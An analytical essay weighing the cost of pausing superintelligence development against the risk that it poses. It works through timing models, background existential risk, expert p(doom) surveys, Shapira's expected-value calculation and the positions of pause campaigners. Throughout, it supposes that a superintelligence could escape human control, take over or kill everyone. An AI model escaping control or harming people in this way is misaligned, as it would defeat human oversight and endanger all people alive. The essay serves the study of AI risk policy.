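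Continuing to develop AI could raise these dangers further. Denkenberger expects nuclear and pandemic risks to grow in the run-up to superintelligence and probably to be solved afterwards. Dickens guesses that widely available AI tools would increase other existential risks, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, while a superintelligence powerful enough to govern the world would reduce them if it did not kill everyone. On either account, a pause that began early enough would delay the dangerous period, but unless the pause were permanent, the benefit would depend on using the time to prepare. Better vaccines, air filtration and early detection of new pathogens would help, and Ord is hopeful about each.

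A pause could also change the chance of war between great powers. Ord guessed that ruling out such wars would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or 1.7 percentage points. That averages 0.017 points a year, some of which comes through AI. A treaty that eased the rivalry over AI could reduce this risk, but a pause that countries enforced with threats, or suspected one another of breaking, could increase it. Even if a ten-year pause doubled the risk while it lasted, it would add only about 0.17 percentage points of existential risk on Ord's guess. The risk of death for people alive now could rise by much more. *Extinction of the human species* cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, though other researchers predict less severe effects on the climate.

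Denkenberger's calculation, like the timing formula, assumes that a successful launch would end background risk at once. If the launch only halved that risk, to 0.05 percent a year, the threshold for a ten-year wait would rise from 9.1 to 9.55 percent. If superintelligence did not change the other risks, a delay would add no existential risk, and any reduction in AI risk would justify it.

### When AI risk outweighs the other dangers

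Pause advocates can accept the full background rate and reply that 0.1 percent a year is tiny beside a 10 or 50 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. This compares a yearly rate with a danger that humanity faces mainly at launch, so it cannot settle the matter alone. With h again as the yearly background risk, dividing the earlier condition for waiting by r gives the share of the remaining AI risk that research must remove each year for waiting to help:

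yearly reduction in AI risk, as a share of r > h × (1 − r) / r

| AI risk if launched now | Share to remove each year, background 0.1% | Share to remove each year, background 1 in 87,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.11% |

The reply is therefore strong for someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous and that research can make it safer. Ord's figures fit this case. His estimate of 10 percent for AI this century combines a 50 percent chance that anyone builds AI more intelligent than humanity with a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control of the future if they do. Given his background rate, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers that 20 percent to below about 19.3 percent.

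At a launch risk of 1 percent, the reply works only if research is very productive or background risk is well below 0.1 percent. Superforecasters give roughly that launch risk and a background risk that low. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if AI that can fully replace human labour arrives by 2070. For the reply to work with their own background estimates, research would have to remove between about 0.1 and 0.8 percent of the danger each year. Combining their figure for AI with Ord's for everything else would raise that requirement to 9 percent and make waiting look much worse than it does on either source's own estimates.

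Some opponents of a permanent ban put background risk far higher. One writer in an online debate about pausing gave AI about a 20 percent chance of destroying the world, but thought a century without AI had a more than 50 percent chance of ending in extinction or severe social decline. A 50 percent chance over a century works out to a constant risk of 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, ten years of research in Denkenberger's example would have to cut AI risk from 10 percent to 3.5 percent to justify the delay. But this calculation treats every severe decline as an existential catastrophe. The writer also expected most of these problems to take generations to become critical, so a short pause would avoid much of the danger. The writer thought carefully designed short pauses could be worthwhile.

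The reply also weakens if a pause lasts longer than its supporters intend. Denkenberger worries that a pause could become permanent. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a 105-year pause would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the same as launching now in Denkenberger's example, even if the AI launched at the end of the pause were perfectly safe.

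## What pause campaigners said waiting would cost, 2023 to 2026

The best-known calls for a pause contain no estimate of the lives or benefits that would be lost to a delay. Campaigners did acknowledge some drawbacks, such as lost profits and the force it might take to stop a country that broke a ban. When critics objected that a pause would delay cures, campaigners mostly replied that people could keep using existing AI and narrow tools, or that superintelligence would kill the people who hoped it would save them. None of the campaigners discussed here relied on the low natural extinction rate.

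### From six months to several decades

The first widely publicised demand for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while they and outside experts wrote shared safety rules. It also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive, but it set no test for this. It expected little hardship from the pause, because people could enjoy a long "AI summer", making good use of existing systems while society adapted to them.

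Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. It discussed whether rivals would catch up during a pause, but not whether patients would wait longer for treatment. As a precedent, it cited the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, after which scientists agreed on safety rules and biotechnology made huge progress. That history suggests a short pause with a clear way to end it can do little harm, but it is weaker evidence about a halt lasting decades.

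Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a TIME article that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long. At the 2025 rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in 30 years. That is the upper limit on lives lost to a 30-year delay if superintelligence would otherwise arrive today. Yudkowsky did not give this figure, and he thought superintelligence would save none of these people because he expected it to kill everyone if launched under present conditions.

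He wrote that to enforce the moratorium, governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it and to run some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation and did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. In an addendum, he argued that people who propose laws and treaties should be honest about the force behind them, so that critics can argue that the policy is not worth it.

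PauseAI, a volunteer movement, announced its first protest in May 2023. According to its *FAQ*, PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general AI until people know how to build provably safe AI and have it under democratic control. Its October 2024 proposal sets no time limit and allows for a permanent ban if nobody ever learns to make such systems safe (PauseAI, 2024).

PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* has a four-sentence answer to the objection that AI will be very beneficial. PauseAI agrees that it could be, but says that it could also cause problems and that more time would help people develop it safely. The group's *Theory of Change* calls pausing "costly", but the costs it describes are the money companies would forgo and the power countries would forgo.

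Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, along with online answers to objections. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time". In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say a ban probably could not last forever and should not. They would prefer to use the time, perhaps several decades, to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, so that future researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. They do not estimate what people would lose by waiting that long.

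The Future of Life Institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was published in October 2025 and had more than 134,000 signatures by August 2026. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a call for a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The statement contains no time limit or estimate of cost. Its preamble says that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". In its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute also looked to AI tools to help solve humanity's most pressing problems.

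A draft treaty from MIRI comes closest to listing the costs of waiting. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that could last decades. They acknowledge that it would forgo beneficial AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the US lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They do not quantify these costs. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments strictly control nuclear power and other industries to prevent disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

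### How safe is safe enough?

The conditions for ending a pause affect its cost, because a stricter standard takes longer to meet. "Provably safe" and "broad scientific consensus" both suggest waiting until very little danger remains. In a 2024 online discussion, a supporter of PauseAI's protests said they would accept up to about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models.

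The timing model shows that such a standard could raise the total risk by making the wait too long. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 30 years, and the total chance of catastrophe, including the risk during the wait, is 3.9 percent. Reaching a launch risk of 1 in 10,000 would take 76 years and raise the total to 7.3 percent, nearly all of it from other dangers. That is still far below the 20 percent risk of launching immediately.

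For people alive now, the same standard would be worse than no pause. With an average 0.75 percent chance of dying each year, a person has an 80 percent chance of living to benefit if developers launch immediately, 86 percent if they wait ten and a half years, and 57 percent if they wait 76 years.

The Statement on Superintelligence also requires strong public support, and PauseAI requires democratic control. These conditions could keep a pause in place after the technical problem is solved. They address dangers that the simple model leaves out, such as a single company or country using a controllable superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

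### Would launching save anyone?

In their online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence could lead to cures far faster than ordinary research. They accept that if it were safe, postponing it would mean more deaths among people who are sick or dying now. But they expect superintelligence to kill "exactly the same people".

The strength of this reply depends on the launch risk. If a launch has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay loses at most about 3 million lives in expectation, based on the number of deaths in 2025. At a risk of 30 percent, the maximum is 44 million, and at 5 percent it is 60 million. Launching may still be a bad idea, since a 30 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths. But a campaigner with a moderate estimate of the risk cannot dismiss the deaths that occur during a pause.

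Yudkowsky and Soares count deaths from delay when they discuss other technologies. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they argue that the US Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by holding back good drugs than it saves by blocking dangerous ones. They also think excessive regulation essentially destroyed the US nuclear power industry, but Scher and colleagues cite the strict treatment of nuclear risks as a model. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for superintelligence because they think a failure would cause human extinction and leave nobody to learn from it, whereas regulators can withdraw a harmful drug. Their disagreement with accelerationists is mainly about how likely extinction is.

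Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest ways to help the sick during a ban, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medical research. People who would die before a cure arrived could have their brains preserved in the hope that future medicine could revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain. If so, widespread preservation would turn many deaths during a pause into long waits for revival. But nobody has revived a preserved person, and almost none of the roughly 60 million people who die each year have their brains preserved.

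Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would endanger their families for a chance at a cure. The same objection applies to a pause, since campaigners have not asked the sick and dying whether they would accept a delay. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* lists many polls in which majorities favour slowing AI. In one from YouGov, 65 percent of US respondents thought keeping AI away from bad actors mattered more than giving everyone its benefits. The poll questions PauseAI summarises do not mention delays to medical treatment.

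### What existing and narrow AI could provide

Campaigners' main reply to the objection that a pause would sacrifice benefits is that it would leave most AI alone. The pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 excluded systems already on the market. PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would stay legal, as would most future models, including image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares would keep ChatGPT and self-driving cars. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that "tool AI" would remain an enormous industry even with limits on computing power. If they are right, a pause would delay only the benefits that depend on more powerful general systems.

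Those may be most of the benefits that people hope for. The exempt tools would also exist without a pause, so they reduce the cost of waiting only to the extent that they leave superintelligence less to add. Assuming a safe launch, the lives lost to a year's delay are

deaths that year × (share superintelligence would prevent − share permitted tools would prevent)

If superintelligence would prevent 80 percent of deaths and the permitted tools 20 percent, a year's delay would mean about 38 million more deaths. If the tools could prevent 70 percent, it would mean about 6 million more. The campaign texts contain no estimate of either share.

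Yudkowsky and Soares's own view suggests that medical research could be much faster with superintelligence than without it. They think superintelligence could overpower humanity because it would be far better at solving problems, and the same ability would make it far better at medical research. They accept that people would miss new AI developments during a ban, including gains from systems that are smarter than today's but not yet dangerous. But they say that society is not asking for most of these developments, and that research can deliver the medical advances people want without superintelligence. Research may be able to deliver particular treatments that way, but that does not mean they would arrive as soon.

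Permitted tools could also make a longer pause worthwhile. In the example where launch risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait for people alive now would grow from about ten and a half years to 17 if these tools and ordinary medicine halved the average yearly chance of dying, from 0.75 to 0.375 percent. Medical progress during a pause would therefore help people directly and allow more time for safety research.

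How much medical work could continue during a pause depends on which AI systems a treaty covered. PauseAI's 2024 proposal covers general systems that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or are expected to be more capable than GPT-4. Many systems in use by late 2026 are more capable than GPT-4, so a pause at that level would stop developers from training replacements for products people already rely on.

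Scher and colleagues would set the limit lower, at 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many to train its R1 model. People could continue to use R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and governments would restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Only monitored facilities could hold more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because the main limit applies to the scale of training, a very large model for medical research would be illegal unless the parties made an exception.

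Campaigners have become more willing to make such exceptions. In 2023 Yudkowsky considered one for AI trained only on biology and biotechnology, provided it could not talk or plan, but said he would drop the idea if it complicated a ban at all. He also wanted to shut down all large computing clusters, which could have restricted the use of existing AI as well. By 2025 he and Soares supported exceptions for medical AI that had adequate oversight and avoided "dangerous generality". They noted that if inspectors could reliably distinguish safe uses of AI chips from forbidden ones, governments could allow more of the safe uses. Research on verification would therefore reduce the benefits lost during a pause.

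Some opponents doubt that exemptions could save much. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause to halting electricity in 1880, arguing that AI will soon drive nearly all economic growth. The essay does identify a weakness in the campaigners' reply, since a world that kept only the electrical devices of 1880 would have had telegraphs but no power grid. The analogy works less well for risk, because delaying electricity would not have reduced any risk of extinction. The essay's answer is that major technologies have always destroyed the world people knew while creating a new one. But people survived those changes, so the comparison will persuade only those who already think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone.

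### Where PauseAI's risk figures come from

PauseAI supports its case with surveys of experts. According to its FAQ, AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 14 percent on average, with a median of 5 percent, while safety researchers average 30 percent. PauseAI then asks readers whether they would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14 percent chance of crashing.

The 14 percent average comes from a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median was 5 percent, so at least half of respondents gave 5 percent or less, and a minority with much higher estimates raised the average. The plane comparison uses the higher number. Staying on the ground also harms no one, whereas people continue to die during a pause. Still, few people would board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing if they could wait for a safer one, so a 5 percent risk also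 supports a pause if research can reduce the danger.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom answered one of its main questions about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned most questions to between 5 and 50 percent of participants, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. Skipped questions therefore introduced little bias. Researchers who ignored the whole survey could still have had different views from those who took part.

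The 30 percent average comes from *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, either because humanity did too little technical safety research or because AI did not do what its users intended. One respondent pointed out that this could include a wonderful future that might have been even better. The answers are relevant to the impersonal view, but Bensinger did not ask about extinction, so they do not give the chance that AI will kill people alive today.

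PauseAI acknowledges that people who work on AI safety and people who build AI may both be biased. Safety researchers often enter the field because they already think AI is dangerous, while developers probably expect AI to do good. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, which may lead them to underestimate the danger. But the people who have studied those ideas were also the most worried to begin with.

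Newer surveys show how strongly the results depend on who answers. In February 2026, people at a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment from any cause by 2100. The results cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports even higher estimates from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard discussion of the subject, surveyed before it began. The question also included the word "unimpeded", which may have led them to ignore the chance that governments would intervene.

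The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a less extreme outcome, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its panel of AI experts gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress up to 2030.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Much less valuable future, from too little safety research | 20% | 30% |
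| The same group | Much less valuable future, because AI did not do what users intended | 30% | 40% |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Very bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 14% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Attendees of an existential-risk meeting, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 40–60% | 50.5% |
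| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | not given |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | not given |

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most are not worried about an existential threat. This does not necessarily contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about problems that seem more likely or closer.

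Most of these figures also do not separate how dangerous superintelligence would be from how likely anyone is to build it. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives an estimate of 40 percent, but according to a note beside it on PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, most of the remaining 60 percent is the chance that humanity pauses. His estimate of the risk from an actual launch must therefore be much higher than 40 percent. The timing model needs the risk from a launch, and using an overall estimate instead would understate it.

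The 2026 expert forecasts come closest to measuring what slower progress might achieve. They put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Many experts said that rapid progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt. But in the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the experts did not assume that a treaty had held it back. A pause might produce different results, for example if developers rushed ahead once it ended. The median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause under rapid progress was 15 percent, so dangers other than AI account for roughly 5 percentage points. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 0.07 percent a year, although it includes many disasters that humanity could survive.

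### Attempts to put a price on waiting

By 2026 campaigners had settled on open-ended demands. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026) calls for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty, and opposes superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to control it. In September the idea gained a prominent supporter in Congress when US Senator Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate halt.

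Some campaigners expect life during a pause to be better in some ways. In *Pause World*, Elmore imagines people deciding together how much AI to build, while a treaty removes the pressure to race. If the treaty worked, these benefits would partly offset the loss of new technology. They also depend on countries cooperating, whereas Yudkowsky's plan allows for airstrikes on those that refuse.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who gave a century without AI a more than 50 percent chance of ending in extinction or severe decline. It argues that poor biosecurity, slow growth and threats to democracy are serious problems, but that none comes close to a 50 percent chance of causing such an outcome within 100 years. It concludes that avoiding these problems would not justify accepting the roughly 20 percent risk of extinction from AI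 that Alexander estimates.

The dangers need to be added together, however. If a century of research made AI perfectly safe, a pause of that length would reduce the overall risk only if everything else combined had less than a 20 percent chance of causing a comparable catastrophe. Ord's total of about 9 percent per century is well below that threshold, but Alexander's estimate of more than 50 percent is far above it.

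Liron Shapira, who supports PauseAI's position, published one of the few full calculations, which was for waiting until 2100. Others have offered rough judgments. The protest supporter who accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk guessed that lower existential risk would outweigh almost any gains over the next 1,000 years, because humanity's future could be much longer than that. This reasoning is close to Bostrom's in 2003 and depends on the impersonal view. The same protest supporter thought curing ageing was worth some risk.

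Another participant in an online discussion would accept a year's delay if it reduced existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points, taking into account the danger of nuclear war and pandemics during the wait. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, a reduction of 0.002 points would be enough. Someone who cared only about the survival of people alive now might want a reduction of about 0.7 points, some 350 times larger, because about 0.7 percent of people die each year. The participant guessed that most people's values would put the figure closer to 0.1 points than to 1, because they care more about their children and humanity's future than about defeating ageing.

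## Liron Shapira's expected-value calculation for pausing until 2100

Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, used explicit numbers to argue that even a very long pause would sacrifice almost nothing compared with what it protects. In *Pausing AI is Positive Expected Value*, he calculated that delaying superintelligence until 2100 has an expected value about 40 percent higher than building it by 2034. He was answering the common objections that PauseAI campaigners ignore the benefits of good AI and that stopping AI would itself be a disaster. He thought no reasonable choice of numbers would support either objection.

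| Input | Value | Shapira's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome, superintelligence by 2034 | 50% | More than he believes, to be generous to optimists |
| Chance of a good outcome, superintelligence in 2100 | 70% | Decades more research on aligning and controlling it |
| Future without superintelligence | $0 | The baseline, with at least a trillion future lives worth living |
| Superintelligence goes wrong | −$10^18 | Those trillion lives lost, at $1 million each |
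| Superintelligence goes well by 2034 | $10^26 | The combined output of a trillion present-day Earths |
| Superintelligence goes well in 2100 | $10^26 − $10^24 | The same, less 1 percent for 66 more years of preventable death and suffering |

The expected value of each choice is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

2034: 0.5 × 10^26 − 0.5 × 10^18 ≈ 5 × 10^25

2100: 0.7 × (10^26 − 10^24) − 0.3 × 10^18 ≈ 6.9 × 10^25

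Shapira rounds the second figure to $7 × 10^25. Delay subtracts $7 × 10^23, while the extra 20 percentage points of safety add $2 × 10^25, about 29 times as much.

World output is measured at roughly $10^14 a year, but Shapira's other inputs are assumptions. The 50 percent is a judgment, and the 70 percent adds 20 points to it, as he invites readers to do with whatever chance they give for 2034. He also chose the 1 percent penalty, which is generous to his opponents. In a billion-year future, the simplest case in Bostrom's 2003 argument, a 66-year delay would lose only about one part in 15 million.

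Most of the dollar figures don't affect the result. A failure costs a hundred-millionth of what a success is worth, so setting that cost to zero gives the same answer. The calculation effectively compares 69 percent of a very large number with 50 percent of the same number.

Shapira's values put never building superintelligence at $0. On these figures, an immediate launch is therefore better than a permanent ban unless its chance of success is below about 1 in 100 million, an implication he does not discuss. This supports the objection that stopping AI is also a disaster, if the stop is permanent. Launching in 2034 would be better than pausing until 2100 if the pause had more than a 28 percent chance of becoming permanent.

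### The missing disaster before 2100

A commenter pointed out that the baseline assumes a world without superintelligence goes well. The commenter argued that civilisation might permanently collapse unless it finds some path to greater intelligence, through AI or otherwise, and that this would wipe out the future too. Shapira replied that he mainly expects the world to keep improving until 2100. He invited the commenter to make the baseline negative, or otherwise adjust the numbers for the chance of a disaster unrelated to superintelligence, but added, "I doubt it'll affect the conclusion."

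Making the baseline negative would change nothing, but only because Shapira values the whole future without superintelligence at $10^18, which is negligible beside $10^26. The larger loss from a collapse in, say, 2070 is the good superintelligence that humanity would otherwise have built in 2100. Shapira's formula omits that loss because he assumes that humanity will reach 2100 able to launch one.

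Multiplying the 2100 branch by the chance of surviving the extra 66 years, as in the timing formula, corrects this. With h as the yearly background risk, and leaving aside the small penalty for delay, waiting wins if

0.7 × e^(−66h) > 0.5

which holds as long as h is below ln(1.4)/66, or about 0.5 percent a year. The table compares several rates with the 50 percent chance from launching in 2034:

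| Background risk per year | Chance of a good outcome from waiting | Success rate needed in 2100 to match launching in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million, Ord's natural rate | 70% | 50.003% |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's rate for all non-AI risk | 66% | 53% |
| 0.3%, if all of Ord's figures are three times too low | 57% | 61% |
| 0.7%, from Scott Alexander's estimate for a century without AI | 44% | 79% |
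| 1% | 36% | 97% |

So Shapira's reply holds for most published estimates of background risk, though with a smaller margin than he implied. At 0.1 percent a year, the correction removes about 4 of the 20 points that waiting gains. If the natural rate were the total, the correction would remove almost nothing. The reply fails at Alexander's rate, which includes severe social decline as well as extinction.

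### Shapira's own estimate of nuclear risk

The 1 percent row matters because Shapira has given that figure himself. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview, he says there is a 1 percent chance each year of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age. In a conversation the same year with Daniel Holz, who chairs the committee that sets the Doomsday Clock, he gave about a 20 percent chance that nuclear war would kill at least half of humanity by 2050, which is also close to 1 percent a year.

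Over 66 years, a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to 48 percent, far more than the 20 points that research is supposed to add to the chance of a good outcome. If every such war permanently ended humanity's prospects, waiting until 2100 would have a 36 percent chance of a good outcome, and Shapira's own figures would favour launching in 2034. Shapira thinks AI overshadows nuclear risk, because he sees a 10 percent chance of AI running out of control within the next year or two. But a successful pause would hold off the AI danger while the nuclear danger kept accumulating.

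The calculation still favours waiting if civilisation would eventually recover from a nuclear war in at least half of cases, and could then launch superintelligence as safely as Shapira expects for 2100. The survivors would reach superintelligence late, perhaps by thousands of years, but on the impersonal view that delay loses little value. Ord and others think the chance of recovery is far higher than half. The *Nuclear weapons problem profile* puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 percent, but the existential risk from one at only about 0.01 percent.

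In another interview, Shapira suggested a 15 or perhaps 20 percent chance of doom from nuclear war over the rest of the century. That is between 0.2 and 0.3 percent a year, and at that rate waiting still comes out ahead by roughly 8 to 11 points.

### How much the 20 points matter

Suppose 66 years of research raised the chance of success from 50 to only 52 percent. Waiting would then improve the chance of a good outcome only if background risk were below about 0.06 percent a year. At Carlsmith's 0.1 percent, waiting would lower that chance to 49 percent. A sceptic about safety research can therefore accept the enormous value Shapira puts on the future, assume a moderate background risk and still reject the pause.

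Shapira addressed his argument to anyone who puts the danger of launching unprepared at 5 percent or more. But at 5 percent, the chance of success is already 95 percent, so a pause can't raise it by 20 points. Even if research made superintelligence perfectly safe by 2100, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year would leave a 94 percent chance of getting there, which is slightly worse than the 95 percent chance of success without waiting.

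Pessimists can accept a much higher background risk and still favor waiting. If the same 20 points doubled the chance of success from 20 to 40 percent, background risk could be as high as 1 percent a year before the advantage disappeared. Shapira says he would put the chance of success in 2034 well below 50 percent, so his argument is stronger on his own beliefs than on the numbers he offers to optimists.

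It is hard to judge from past research whether a gain of 20 points is plausible. Critics of a pause note that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general system to study. They worked mostly on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and the critics think they achieved little. If a pause began now, researchers would be better placed because they could study existing models. But they could not test their ideas on more capable ones, and a method that works on today's models may fail on a superintelligence.

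Shapira is more hopeful about theory. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a June 2026 interview, he says he would stop frontier development today, with existing models still in use, until researchers have some theoretical way to understand what a superintelligence would want. He regards this work as badly neglected. If he is right, some of the 20-point gain might come early. A pause that achieved the whole gain in 20 years would be worthwhile at any background risk below about 1.7 percent a year. His calculation compares only two dates, so it cannot show that 2100 is better than 2054.

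One participant in an online debate thought a well-timed pause of just two years could cut the risk of an AI takeover by a third or a half. The pause would begin once AI could do all safety-relevant work, so researchers would have better tools and more relevant systems to study. The participant put the risk of a takeover at about 30 percent. Cutting that by a third would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 70 to 80 percent. Background risk would have to exceed 6 percent a year during the pause to cancel that gain. Shapira's calculation runs into trouble mostly because it spreads the gain over 66 years.

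### How much the size of the future matters

The 20-point gain decides the result once the future is large enough to make 66 years a minor loss. Replacing $10^26 with a number a billion times larger would multiply both sides equally and leave the break-even background risk unchanged. If the penalty for delay stayed at $10^24, the value of success could be up to 28 times smaller before launching in 2034 became the better choice.

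A yearly discount rate above about 0.5 percent would reverse the conclusion even if humanity faced no background risk in the meantime, because discounting reduces the value of a success in 2100 in the same way.

The assumed size of the future changes the result most for people who do not count future lives. For someone alive today with a 0.75 percent yearly chance of dying, a 66-year delay lowers the chance of living to see a good outcome from 50 to 43 percent, even if research raises the success rate to 70 percent. The success rate would have to reach 82 percent to offset the risk of dying during the delay. These figures are still too favourable to waiting, because the average death rate ignores ageing, and a person who is 30 in 2034 would be 96 in 2100.

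In *Live Q&A*, a livestream from April 2026, Shapira calls the pause he proposes "a giant cost", says it would make cancer harder to cure, and admits he would wish for faster progress if he became ill himself. In the June interview, one of the hosts warned that a pause would cause a depression, because companies were spending more than a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure and needed growth to repay it. Shapira doubted this, arguing that existing AI could justify the investment. The dispute has a negligible effect on his formula, because the loss of a full year of world output would equal about a trillionth of the value of success.

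*Guys I might be an e/acc* reaches the opposite conclusion by counting mainly deaths. The title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. The writer assumes that a ten-year pause would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, from 10 to 5 percent. At 60 million deaths a year, 600 million more people would die before superintelligence arrived, while the expected death toll from AI would fall by 400 million, a net increase of 200 million deaths. The writer cares very little about whether humanity continues after the people now alive, and so ends up slightly against pausing. One reader replied that the difference is only about 6 percent of the total deaths on either side, so a small error could reverse it. The two sides would be equal if the pause reduced the risk by 7.5 percentage points instead of 5.

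The same commenter on Shapira's post also denied that a universe run by AI with inhuman goals would be worthless, even if the AI only made paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal. The commenter thought such a future might have at least a tenth of the value of a good one, and possibly equal value. Shapira called this the crux of their disagreement and accepted that anyone who thinks that outcome is good could use the formula to argue for rushing AI development.

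The concession matters more when combined with background risk. If a failed launch still produced half the value of a successful one, waiting until 2100 would be better only if background risk were below about 0.2 percent a year, because a collapse would lose even that half. The commenter and Shapira agreed that an AI that creates suffering on a vast scale would be the worst outcome, and Shapira counts that possibility as a further reason to wait.

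## Marc Andreessen's manifesto and the count of deaths from delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published about seven months after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He called deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Shapira, by contrast, treated deaths during a pause as a 1 percent loss from an enormous future.

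Andreessen says AI could fix scores of causes of death, of which he names three (car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war). He does not estimate how many people AI would save from any of them, or how soon. He gives numbers on other subjects, including a future population of 50 billion and a thousandfold increase in energy use. He ends with a list of people to read instead of citations.

Andreessen's examples are a weak case against the kind of pause campaigners want. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, about 2 percent of all deaths, and friendly fire kills far fewer. Self-driving cars don't need superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep them. Road deaths are a better argument against rules that specifically slow self-driving cars.

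Andreessen assigns no probability to an AI catastrophe, and he lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. But if blocking a life-saving AI is a form of murder, as he argues, then rushing out an AI that kills people is also a form of murder.

### The numbers other opponents of a slowdown use

Andreessen's reading list includes Based Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) explains. Verdon is a physicist who founded effective accelerationism. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he opposed a pause but said that nobody can estimate the loss from stopping AI, because AI produces other technologies and can improve itself. If he is right, nobody can show that the loss outweighs the danger.

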